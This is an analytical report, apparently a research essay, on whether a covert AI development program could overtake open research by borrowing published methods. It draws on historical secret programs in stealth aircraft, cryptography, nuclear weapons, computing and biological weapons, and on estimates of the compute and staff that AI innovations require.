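The longer each of the program's discoveries stays private, the more slowly it can make them and still keep a lead. Suppose it makes each one a year before it could have borrowed the same result. At any moment its private advances are then worth one year of its own discoveries. With equal compute, full absorption and a three-month delay, it can stay ahead by making discoveries a quarter as fast as the whole open field. With a tenth of the compute, it has to make them more than twice as fast. At that level of compute, it still has to be slightly faster than the whole open field if its discoveries stay ahead for two years, and nearly half as fast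 if they stay ahead for five.

This requirement is very hard for a small team to meet unless its secrets last a long time. Mansfield found that rivals imitated about 60% of patented innovations within four years, but those rivals could study a product on the market. We can't infer from that figure, or from the lead of closed AI companies, how long open researchers would take to rediscover a method when they have no sign that it exists.

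A private advance can be a new combination of existing ideas. Cohen and Levinthal cite March and Simon's suggestion that most innovations come from borrowing rather than invention, and they argue that people with diverse knowledge are better at making new connections. A hundred published methods form 4,950 pairs, many of which nobody will have tested. Open-source development may also miss good combinations. Bostrom raised the possibility that its contributors pursue the nearest improvement instead of searching patiently for the best overall design.

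If combining public advances made training 1.3 times more efficient, that would be enough for a lead in the most favourable case above. But the program would have to run experiments to find out which combinations work, and those combinations would be easier for others to rediscover because they have the same parts.

### What openness does for a small group

In Bostrom's race, the winner adds a final insight to a body of shared ideas, and this improves a small group's chances. To see by how much, suppose that a large group has ten times as many researchers as a small one, and that success takes three discoveries in a fixed order. A group's chance of making its next discovery at any moment is proportional to its size, and groups can use shared discoveries immediately.

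| What the groups share before the final discovery | Small group's chance of finishing first |
|---|---|
| Neither shares anything | 0.7% |
| Both share everything | 9.1% |
| Only the large group shares | 10.0% |

Sharing makes the small group about 14 times more likely to win. If it then hides its own discoveries while continuing to use the large group's, its chance rises by only about one more percentage point. A small secret program in this situation therefore gains far more from using other people's discoveries than from hiding its own.

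The example leaves out compute, which can change the result. Bostrom expected openness to help small groups if enough computing power already existed and only an algorithmic discovery was missing. If hardware was the main constraint, openness would favour the already rich and powerful, because money buys computing power more reliably than it buys a breakthrough. For a program with a tenth of the compute, the final insight would have to be worth a factor of 13 under the assumptions used earlier, and few single insights are that large.

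Even a small lead could matter when competitors are close, because a modest private advance can change who is in front. Bostrom argued that openness tends to bring competitors closer together. Mansfield's results from manufacturing fit this, since industries whose products were easy to imitate tended to be less concentrated. Close competition also makes it harder for a cautious developer to stop. In Bostrom's example, a developer that spent six extra months making a new system safe might lose its lead to one that did not.

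Timing also affects how much open publication helps a secret program. Bostrom noted that if the most dangerous stage of AI development is still far off, research published now will probably have spread by then even without publication. A developer could in principle publish freely at first and stop later. On this view, a secret program benefits most from what others publish shortly before that stage, because it would otherwise have had little time to learn the same things.

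## Have secret programs in other fields overtaken the open science they used?

Governments and companies have run secret research alongside open science for most of the past century, mainly in weapons and cryptography. Some took published results, added their own work and stayed ahead for years. Others copied at great expense and at best caught up. Their histories give some idea of how large a private advance can be and how long others take to find it, both of which had to be assumed in the calculations above.

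Governments kept these programs secret for different lengths of time and from different people. The US government announced its stealth aircraft program after six years, while GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, kept one of its discoveries secret for 27 years. Only the Soviet Union, with its biological weapons program, had to hide a breach of a treaty.

### A Soviet theory and an American aircraft

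By the early 1970s, Soviet-made air defences were so effective that American aircraft seemed to have little chance of surviving a major war. In 1974 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a program to build aircraft that radar could hardly detect. They aimed to cut the distance at which Soviet radar could detect an aircraft by a factor of ten, according to *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021). A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so the aircraft had to reflect 10,000 times less radar energy.

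Shape mattered more than materials, and engineers needed to know how a shape would scatter radar waves before they built it. Existing theory worked better for smooth surfaces than for edges. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute, found a way to account for the waves that edges scatter and published it openly in Russian in 1962. The US Air Force produced an unclassified English translation of his *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* in 1971.

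Two American companies, Lockheed and Northrop, used the theory, and accounts differ on which benefited more. Lockheed Martin's *Denys Overholser* (2026) tells how Overholser, a Lockheed engineer, came across a translated Soviet paper and realised he could predict an aircraft's radar reflections. The result was Echo 1, a computer program that estimated a design's radar signature. Westwick thinks Northrop's team made more use of Ufimtsev's work. Northrop had employed a group of radar physicists since the early 1960s, so it had people who could recognise a breakthrough in a foreign book.

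Much of the other research behind stealth was also unclassified, including American work on radar scattering and on computers that keep an unstable aircraft flying. In secret, the companies combined all this research into working designs, developed radar-absorbing materials and learned to build to unprecedented tolerances. According to DARPA's *Have Blue and stealth technology*, Lockheed's prototype first flew in 1977, and the F-117A, the first stealth attack aircraft, entered service in October 1983.

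The lead lasted for decades. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) reported that no other country had yet fielded a bomber like Northrop's B-2, which had entered service 30 years earlier. China's J-20 was perhaps as good as the F-117 in some respects and worse in others, 36 years after the F-117 entered service by DARPA's date. (The Diplomat dates the F-117 to 1987, which conflicts with both DARPA and Westwick.)

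Secrecy explains little of this lead. The Pentagon gave the program its highest level of classification in 1976, acknowledged its existence in 1980 and did not reveal the F-117 until November 1988. But Soviet analysts had learned about stealth from American trade magazines by 1975, and the crucial theory was Soviet. Westwick thinks manufacturing mattered more. Kelly Johnson, who founded Lockheed's secret design group, the Skunk Works, said of an earlier spy plane that the Soviets couldn't have built it even with the blueprints, because they couldn't cut, shape and weld titanium.

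In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) make the same point about advanced weapons in general. They argue that weapons have become so complex that they are now harder to imitate, despite globalisation and better communications. Many scholars of international relations had assumed that rising states could close a military gap fairly easily by free-riding on the leader's research.

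Secrecy also added perhaps 15% to the cost of the B-2 and put a barrier between its designers and the people building it. It nearly kept Lockheed out of the stealth program. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* recounts that DARPA did not invite the company to bid in 1974 because Lockheed was not free to mention the low-radar aircraft it had built for the CIA. But secrecy also meant that few auditors and no congressional committees could interfere, and Lockheed got its prototype from contract to first flight in 20 months.

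### What cryptographers kept to themselves

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armed forces had to distribute and protect huge numbers of keys. James Ellis of GCHQ assumed this was unavoidable until he found a wartime Bell Telephone report describing a way to protect phone calls without a key. The person receiving the call added noise to the line and subtracted it afterwards, so an eavesdropper heard only the noise. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls wondering one night whether written messages could be protected the same way, and proving within minutes that in theory they could.

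The proof uses three enormous public lookup tables. The recipient picks a random number k, looks up the corresponding x in the first table and sends x openly. The sender finds the entry for x and the message in the second table and sends back the result, z. The recipient uses k and z to look up the message in the third table. If the tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper who knows x and z can't work out k.

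Ellis wrote this up in an internal report in January 1970, but it gave no practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks supplied one in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends the product N. The sender raises the message M to the power N and returns the remainder after dividing by N:

C = M^N (mod N)

Anyone who knows P and Q can reverse this easily, while an eavesdropper would first have to factorise N. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, described a different method in January 1974 and a simpler one in August 1976.

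Academic researchers made the same discoveries without knowing about GCHQ's work. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed the general idea at a conference in June 1976 and published their own practical method, nearly identical to Williamson's simpler one, that November. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA, of which Cocks's method is a special case. GCHQ led by more than six years on the general idea, almost three and a half years on RSA and three months on the Diffie–Hellman method. Ellis says, though, that Williamson thought of the last method long before he wrote it up. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* dates all the British work to 1973, but the internal reports that Ellis lists run from 1970 to 1976.

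GCHQ revealed all this only in December 1997. Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. It is unclear what GCHQ gained from its lead, because Ellis deliberately left applications out of his account. Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British never saw the technique as a way of managing keys and did not think of digital signatures, which let a recipient check who wrote a message. Ellis's account contradicts the point about keys, since it begins with the burden of managing them. The point about signatures is stronger, because they came from the open researchers and became one of the technique's most important uses.

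A discovery at IBM stayed private for much longer. In the early 1970s, a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between the bank's cash machines and computers. IBM's team designed a cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard, or DES, in 1977. The team had also discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. Coppersmith, one of the designers, writes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team knew the method well by 1974.

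The attacker has the target machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes the same secret key into both messages, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them, and the attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key. Some differences lead to particular later differences more often than they would by chance. With enough pairs, these patterns reveal the key. IBM designed the cipher's internal tables to weaken the patterns, so even the best version of the attack needs more than 10^15 bytes of text that the attacker has chosen.

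IBM published the complete cipher but not the reasons behind its design. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, IBM decided that explaining the design would reveal the attack and weaken the country's advantage in cryptography. Outsiders had the cipher for over a decade and worked out several of its design rules. But some of the ideas behind the attack first appeared openly in 1988, and the full method only in 1990, 14 to 16 years after IBM knew it.

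### An original attack that was worse than the published one

In May 2012 investigators discovered Flame, spying software that had infected computers in the Middle East, mostly in Iran. Unnamed officials told the Washington Post that it was a joint American and Israeli project. Flame spread by posing as a Windows update, with what looked like a valid Microsoft signature.

Its makers had forged the signature by exploiting MD5, a hash function, which condenses a file of any length into a short fingerprint. A digital signature is computed from that fingerprint, so if an attacker can construct a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, a signature on the first is also valid for the second. Academic researchers had first produced two files with the same MD5 fingerprint in 2004, and later found how to do it when the attacker chooses how each file begins.

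Marc Stevens, who had helped develop the published attack, expected to find it inside Flame but found a previously unknown variant. CWI, the Dutch research institute where he worked, said that designing the variant had required world-class cryptanalysis. The institute also thought it reasonable to assume that work on the variant had begun before June 2009, when Stevens's method became public.

On closer analysis, Flame's method appears less efficient than the published attack. In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens reconstructed the method and estimated that it took about 2^49.3 MD5 operations, roughly 27 times the 2^44.55 needed for the published attack. Their lower bound for any version of Flame's method was still about four times the published figure. They found considerable expertise but "no indications at all of superior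 techniques", and guessed that the makers wanted something that worked in reasonable time and didn't care about elegance.

Flame is therefore a poor example of a secret program overtaking open research in method, though its makers were ahead in how they used the method. Microsoft had been moving away from MD5 since at least 2008 but had overlooked one licensing service, which Flame's makers found. Each attempt needed about 40,000 hours of processor time, which an academic group could have obtained, and their software went undetected for at least two years. A secret program can do original work that is less efficient than the best public methods, and the inefficiency may not stop it from doing harm.

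### Atomic bombs from libraries and from spies

In 1964 managers at Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, wondered whether a small country could design an atomic bomb from published information alone. In what was called the Nth Country Experiment, they gave the task to young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design and had no access to secrets (National Security Archive, 2025). The design took three physicists a total of three person-years, mostly part-time, and was finished in December 1966. A Livermore weapons designer later told them that their bomb would have exploded with about the force of the one dropped on Hiroshima.

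Using open literature, they had thus caught up with the weapons of 1945 about 21 years late. Unlike the wartime scientists, they knew that a bomb could be built, which was a large advantage. They chose the harder of the two known designs, partly because it was more interesting. But they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without tests, though the United States had exploded its first in 1952.

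The physicists also came close to stating the parity argument. They wrote in Frank (1967), *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, that a country that wanted to be at the forefront would need its own general research program, but an Nth country "could be content to use results as they become available" while others paid for nearly all the research.

Their success has limits as evidence. The laboratory made the physicists put every technical question in writing, to keep senior colleagues from giving anything away through their reactions. But those colleagues stood in for the engineers who would have run the country's experiments, and an ordinary small country would not have had such good engineers. The three physicists were also in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and not just any three would have succeeded. They produced only a design, and a country would still have needed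 plutonium to build the weapon. The laboratory estimated that a plant to produce it would cost about $60 million, plus around $10 million a year to run, including several hundred staff.

The Soviet Union built the plants as well as the bomb, but not from open literature alone. Within a week of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which compares the atomic spies with possible thieves of AI research, tries to distinguish between what the Soviets learned from this report and what they stole.

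The Soviets learned from the Smyth Report how large an effort the bomb required and which production methods were promising. Soviet managers used it as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of engineers new to the subject. The report left out the details of the bomb, which spies supplied. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists on the American project, each passed on the design, which reassured the Soviets that it was not a trick. Altogether, spies handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material.

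The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of the American plutonium bomb of 1945. Soviet scientists could probably have built a bomb within a few years without spying, so espionage only saved them time. Only the Smyth Report's contribution counts as free-riding on open research. The report helped mostly with production, which was most of the work.

The Soviets copied the American design because Stalin thought that would be fastest and most reliable, and because the project's leaders had reason to fear execution if the first test failed. They did not lack talent, and in 1951 they went on to test a bomb of their own design.

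### Copying a whole industry

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same software. In December 1967 the Soviet government decided to build a compatible family, known as the Unified System, with its allies in eastern Europe. IBM's manuals described how the machines behaved, but Soviet engineers also obtained hardware and software despite western export controls. They still had to design and manufacture the circuits, disks and tapes themselves.

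The first Soviet copies of IBM's System/360 reached customers in the early 1970s, some seven years after IBM delivered the originals. By then IBM had introduced the successor, System/370. Soviet users gained a great deal of ready-made software, which was the main reason for copying IBM. But the copiers were always following a design that IBM was about to replace, and they never caught up. Some of the country's best computer designers, including Sergei Lebedev, opposed the policy because they feared that giving up Soviet designs would leave the country dependent. This risk resembles the lockout that Cohen and Levinthal describe.

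### A program hidden from a treaty

The Soviet biological weapons program is the closest of these cases to a covert program under an AI agreement. The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the treaty that banned such weapons, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. At about the same time, Soviet leaders greatly expanded their program. They placed much of it in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also did real work in medicine and biotechnology. At its height the program employed tens of thousands of people.

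The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program well. An accident at a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not grasp the program's size until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. The treaty provided for no routine inspections, so the program had to deceive foreign intelligence services but not inspectors.

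The Soviet Union had by far the world's largest capacity for biological warfare, partly because the United States had ended its own offensive program in 1969. The Soviet program went far beyond what the Biological Weapons Convention allowed, but its biology borrowed from published western research and remained behind it. Soviet leaders had hoped that modern biology would produce much better weapons, but the known results were modest for an effort of that size. The case shows that a program can gain a dangerous lead in weapons without overtaking anyone's research, if everyone else has agreed to stop developing them.

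### What the leaders had

| Case | Borrowed | Added in secret | Position reached | How long a lead lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth aircraft | Soviet scattering theory, unclassified American research | Design software, materials, manufacturing | Clearly ahead | Over 30 years for the B-2 |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ | Known mathematics, an idea from a telephone report | The general idea and working methods | Ahead | 6 years for the idea, 3.4 for RSA, 3 months for Diffie–Hellman |
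| Differential cryptanalysis at IBM | General knowledge of ciphers | A new attack and a defence against it | Ahead | 14 to 16 years |
| Flame | Published attacks on MD5 | A costlier variant, a forged Microsoft signature | Behind in method, ahead in use | Undetected for at least 2 years |
| Nth Country Experiment | Unclassified physics and engineering | Three person-years of design work | Level with 1945, on paper | No lead |
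| First Soviet atomic bomb | Smyth Report, plus stolen designs | An industry to produce the material | Level with 1945, in 1949 | No lead |
| Soviet copies of System/360 | IBM's architecture and software | Circuits and factories | About 7 years behind | No lead |
| Soviet biological weapons | Published biology | A very large organisation | Ahead in weapons, behind in science | Hidden for 17 years after the treaty took effect |

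All three programs that clearly passed the open frontier employed researchers who did original work in the field. That fits the first half of the parity argument's third step, that a program must do its own research to get ahead. The second half, that borrowed work stops helping at that point, fits the cases poorly. Lockheed and Northrop used Ufimtsev's theory to build something new, since there were no Soviet stealth aircraft to catch up with. Ellis likewise started from someone else's report and reached a conclusion that its author had not.

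Having good researchers was not enough, though. The Soviet bomb project and the Livermore experiment had excellent physicists and only caught up, largely because that was their assignment. They are therefore weaker evidence for the parity argument than they first appear. When a program stops at parity because its leaders want a reliable copy, we learn little about whether it could have gone further. The Unified System is better evidence, since its designers wanted modern computers and IBM kept advancing while they copied.

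In cryptography, a single idea could be decisive, and testing it cost almost nothing. Cocks's method fits on one line, and a handful of people could develop it in secret. But the lead was fragile, because a few academics with almost no budget could have the same idea. Stealth required more than one idea. Westwick describes a combination of advances in several fields, after about twenty years of government spending on radar research. It took two large companies to turn those advances into aircraft, and the lead lasted long after the basic idea became public.

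GCHQ's kind of success would be the easiest for a small covert program to copy, but the program should expect such a lead to end suddenly. A lead like the one in stealth lasts longer, but it requires an industry that is hard to hide from anyone looking for it.

### Successes and failures that nobody knows about

These cases are a biased sample. Ellis explains that secret cryptographic work normally becomes public only once its owners are sure that further secrecy has no benefit, which means the most valuable leads over open research are the last to appear. GCHQ waited 24 years after Cocks's report, so an equally important discovery from 2010 might not become public until 2034. Schneier noted after the British announcement that nobody outside knew whether the NSA had found public-key cryptography even earlier.

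Failures also drop out of the record, because an agency has little reason to declassify a project that spent years rediscovering what was already in the journals, and historians have little reason to write about one. If a hundred secret teams tried to get ahead of open research between 1950 and 1990 and three succeeded, those three would be famous and most of the others would have left only budget entries. We therefore can't calculate a success rate from these cases. They do show that a secret program can get ahead of open science and keep its lead for anywhere from a few months to several decades.

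Open researchers were sometimes first even in cryptography, which counts against Turchin's claim that secret organisations always outperform public knowledge, since cryptography is his own example. Ellis acknowledges that GCHQ did not anticipate one early family of published public-key methods, although those methods turned out to be weak. Flame's makers used a less efficient attack than the published ones, even though the public literature was available to them.

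### How far AI resembles these cases

AI algorithms resemble cryptography in some ways. A new training method may take a few pages to describe, and its owner can keep it secret while using its results. DES especially resembles an open-weight model whose developer withholds the training recipe, because outsiders could examine every part of the cipher without learning why IBM had built it that way. The important difference is that an AI researcher may need many chips to find out whether a promising idea works at full size, whereas Cocks could check his method with pencil and paper.

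AI is more like stealth or the atomic bomb in its need for equipment. The Livermore physicists could design a weapon from a library, but a country would then have needed a reactor to build it, much as a program with every published training method still needs chips. But control of materials can fail if better methods leak. After the war, the western Allies tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore. The stolen American design helped the Soviets get around this obstacle because it used plutonium, which they could make from the poorer ore they had. A private advance in algorithmic efficiency could weaken controls on chips in the same way.

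*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that stolen ideas would matter less if AI progress comes mainly from making existing systems larger. The same reasoning applies to ideas taken from open papers. The paper also says that spies can't easily steal researchers' sense of which problems are worth pursuing. A secret program can't easily get that from published research either.

No earlier free-rider had anything like open weights, which give a covert AI program a working model. The Smyth Report helped Soviet engineers build their own factories, and they also had IBM's manuals, but they still had to build the bomb and the computers themselves. The long delays in the Soviet cases therefore probably overstate how long a covert AI program would take to reach parity in capability. They may be a better guide to how long the program would take to build the industry behind the next model, especially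 if it had to make its own chips.

The cryptographic cases also show how long discoveries can stay private, which affects how fast a program must make them to stay ahead. One program in the earlier calculation had a tenth of the open developer's compute and absorbed all open research after a three-month delay. If its discoveries stayed private for about 3.4 years, as Cocks's did, it could lead by making them around 70% as fast as the entire open field. If they stayed private for 15 years, like IBM's, about 16% as fast would be enough.

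A fifteen-year lead seems very unlikely in AI. In the early 1970s, most professional cryptographers worked for governments, and the open field was tiny. A covert AI program would instead have a few researchers competing with many thousands of people, and a growing number of AI systems, all looking for the same improvements.

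## How much research of its own does a program need to pass published methods?

Most new ideas in AI need experiments, which require chips. A covert program could pass the open frontier with a small laboratory if useful methods take little compute to find. Otherwise, it would have to outspend or outthink open developers who have far more compute.

### What past ideas cost to find

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the computing resources used to develop 36 successful innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. All of them went into two leading open-weight models of 2024, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or into the earlier models they built on. For each innovation, Barnett added up the computation in the original paper's experiments and noted the capacity of the hardware.

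About half of the innovations needed no more hardware than eight H100s. About half also took less total computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. The table converts some of Barnett's totals into running time on eight H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

| Innovation | Reported experiments (FLOP) | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the basic network design | 4.0 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours |
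| FlashAttention, a faster way to do the transformer's main calculation | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for balancing model size and data | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1 year |
| Multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's way of saving memory | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.5 years |
| Multi-token prediction, training a model to predict several words ahead | 3.9 × 10^23 | 4 years |

The transformer's inventors used a single machine with less than a tenth of one H100's capacity. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation, mostly because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips at once. One method of splitting a model across chips needed the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

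Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival states. Researchers with few chips could run them for longer. Eight H100s could do about 10^23 operations in a year, more than the reported experiments behind 29 of the 36 innovations used. A shortage might also push researchers towards methods that suit small systems, which developers with plenty of chips have less reason to look for.

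These figures probably understate the resources that research needs. Only 23 of the papers gave enough detail for a hardware estimate, and eight of the ten innovations that used the most computation are among the other 13. Barnett also leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the earlier research that each idea built on.

The computation needed to develop new methods is also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, it grew about 2.5-fold a year, while hardware capacity roughly doubled. If both trends continue until 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. That is the most computation that Scher and colleagues would allow for an entire training run, and eight H100s would take ten years to do it.

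### Small tests can give the wrong answer

A program may spend much more effort on ideas that fail than on ideas that work. In Patel's interview *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*, Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, says that even a brilliant idea that seems sure to succeed has about a 2% chance of working. This is a rough remark, not a measurement, but at that rate a program would need to try 35 such ideas for an even chance of at least one success.

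Dean, Google's chief scientist, says the company's researchers test many ideas at small scale, try the promising ones at medium scale, and move those that succeed there into larger experiments. He suggests starting at a thousandth of full size. A thousandth of the speculative estimate for GPT-5's training compute is 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, so a single test would take eight months on eight H100s or two days on a thousand. A program planning a smaller final run could use smaller tests, but it would be aiming for a weaker model.

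Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) measured this effect in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. An optimizer is the rule by which training adjusts a model's weights. Inventors of new optimizers had claimed that their methods made training 1.4 to 2 times faster than the standard one, AdamW. Wen and colleagues carefully tuned ten optimizers and compared them on models of four sizes. The best type was 1.4 times faster than AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion, which is still tiny by current standards.

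This difference could mislead a covert program. Under the earlier assumptions, a program with as many chips as the open developers needs a private advance of about 1.3 to lead. It could conclude from the small test that a new optimizer was enough, when the larger test would show that it wasn't.

A small test can also make a good method look bad. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying reinforcement learning, which would keep eight GPUs busy for nearly six years. They found that a model's success rate follows an S-shaped curve as compute, C, increases:

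r(C) = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

The model starts with success rate r₀ and approaches a ceiling, A. It makes half of the gain by C_mid, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first published in 2024, training on larger batches and allowing longer answers both raise the ceiling but slow the early gains.

Suppose one method has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway there after 1,000 GPU-hours, while another has a ceiling of 70% and takes 3,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. Both start from zero, and B is 1 for both. After 1,000 hours, the first method scores 30% and the second 17.5%. The second takes the lead only after 11,000 hours, so a program that stopped testing before then would reject the better method.

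Fitting the curve helps avoid this mistake. Khatri and colleagues used the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run to predict its result at 100,000, and the first 16,000 hours of another to predict its result at 45,000. Both predictions were close, but they covered only a two- or threefold increase in compute, so they don't show that a few chips can replace a large cluster.

### Ideas that are cheap to find and expensive to use

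The best methods may also help a small program less than a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how the value of published improvements changes with scale. They altered small transformers one component at a time and measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same result. Most individual improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

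Gundlach and colleagues also compared transformers with LSTMs, the older network design that transformers replaced. The transformer was about 8 times more efficient at one level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a higher one. They extrapolated these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. They estimate that, at that scale, all the improvements they studied together reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3,360 compared with an LSTM. At 10^16 FLOP, the factor might be only about 20.

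The switch to transformers and the adoption of the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the saving at 2023 scale, measured logarithmically. Under the Chinchilla rule, developers with more compute should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. An earlier rule favoured larger models with less data. The two rules give similar results in small runs but diverge in large ones.

The exact figures are uncertain. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning or run experiments on data quality, which Epoch AI thinks explains much of the progress. But Wen and colleagues also found that an improvement's value can change with scale, and in their case it shrank.

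Barnett estimates how much compute it takes to introduce an idea, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much compute the idea saves someone who uses it, so both can be right. The transformer took very little compute to introduce, but it saves the most in huge training runs. A covert program could make a discovery like that on a few chips and still gain little from it if it can't do training runs that large.

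Discovering the Chinchilla rule, by contrast, took about 10^23 FLOP, partly because seeing the pattern required training models of many sizes. The earlier rule was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some useful algorithms might make small models worse, in which case a program with few chips would reject them. Similarly, Epoch AI says that training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time at GPT-2's size, though it became very important later.

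Open weights reduce this problem for some kinds of research. A program that wants to try a new way of training models to reason can start with a large downloaded model, without paying for its pretraining. It can't test a new network design that way, because the downloaded weights were trained for the old design.

Gundlach and colleagues also point out that measured open progress depends on the baseline. If developers train the same type of transformer with more compute each year, their algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer. A program that has read the transformer paper already knows the method and lacks only the compute. The earlier calculation, in which open efficiency tripled every year, may therefore overstate how much new knowledge a free-rider has to absorb, though not the disadvantage of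 having fewer chips.

### What published papers leave out

A paper can easily describe a new network design or optimizer, but not a large collection of training tasks. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are tasks that a model can attempt and a computer can score, such as repairing a faulty program until it passes its tests. A paper can explain how to make environments without including the thousands made for the research. Epoch AI says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments.

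Scher also says developers could slow hidden projects by keeping high-quality environments secret. Secrets about algorithms are harder to protect because they are often small enough for a departing employee to remember.

Data preparation is only partly secret. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer collections made training 12 times more efficient, and the newer model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The main change in the data was better selection. OpenWebText (2019) contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while UltraFineWeb (2025) draws on the whole web and uses a trained classifier to choose pages that should improve a model.

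Anyone can download these collections, so a covert program gets those gains for almost nothing. Patel and Han did not test companies' private data, material written by experts, or text generated by other models. They also warn that careful selection may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from weaker material. It is therefore unclear how much private data adds at the frontier.

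Some knowledge is specific to a particular set of machines. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI staff on how they trained that model. They could not reuse exactly the same software they had used for GPT-4, and no single cluster had enough chips, so they had to connect several. They did large trial runs first to reduce the risk. For the next tenfold increase in scale, their chief system architect wanted to design the training job and its protection against hardware failures together. A published description of such a system would be of limited use to a program with different chips and networks.

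Other knowledge comes from experience. OpenAI's engineers spent much of the training run watching graphs, and about half of what looked bad turned out to be fine. They also investigated a rare fault that stopped the run once in every hundred or thousand steps and would have been easy to ignore. Shazeer says the largest experiments happen only once, so the staff have to work out from a single result why an experiment succeeded or failed. An engineer who has seen several such runs probably knows things that nobody has written down.

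A small covert program could do without much of this. It wouldn't need to know how to join several clusters if it had only one. It would still need good environments and people who can tell a fault from a harmless fluctuation.

### How many people can push the frontier?

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They started from the roughly 2,700 contributors named for six prominent models, then allowed for companies that publish no such list. They believe a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI research laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget to develop a frontier model.

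About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher later estimated that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter for frontier development, assuming that people rather than AI systems still do most of the research.

Some leading open models needed relatively few people. The papers for DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 each list between 168 and 199 contributors, compared with 470 for GPT-5 and 1,135 for Gemini 1.5. Companies count contributors differently, so these lists are a rough guide, but they suggest that a few hundred people can build a strong model by combining borrowed and original methods.

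That makes a covert team feasible for a large state, but its members would be hard to replace. A team of 200 would equal 4% of the leading companies' technical staff. If the critical group numbers in the hundreds, losing a few experienced people could set the program back. A state could train replacements, but secrecy would slow their learning.

Scher and colleagues think governments might be able to track a significant fraction of the top researchers. They expect a determined intelligence service to notice most large efforts that combine many researchers with many AI chips. They are less confident about small groups exploring alternatives to today's methods, which might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. Such groups would be the hardest to detect, but they would also be working furthest from what open research has shown to work.

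### How far borrowed work still helps

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much a developer can borrow while advancing the open frontier. Barnett found 17 of the catalogued innovations in the model, and DeepSeek had developed only five of them. That share may be too high, because developers tend to cite their own work. By Barnett's figures, the experiments behind the five used about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the computation used for DeepSeek-R1, which the company built on V3. A thousand H100s could repeat those experiments in about 16 days, though finding the ideas would have taken more computation.

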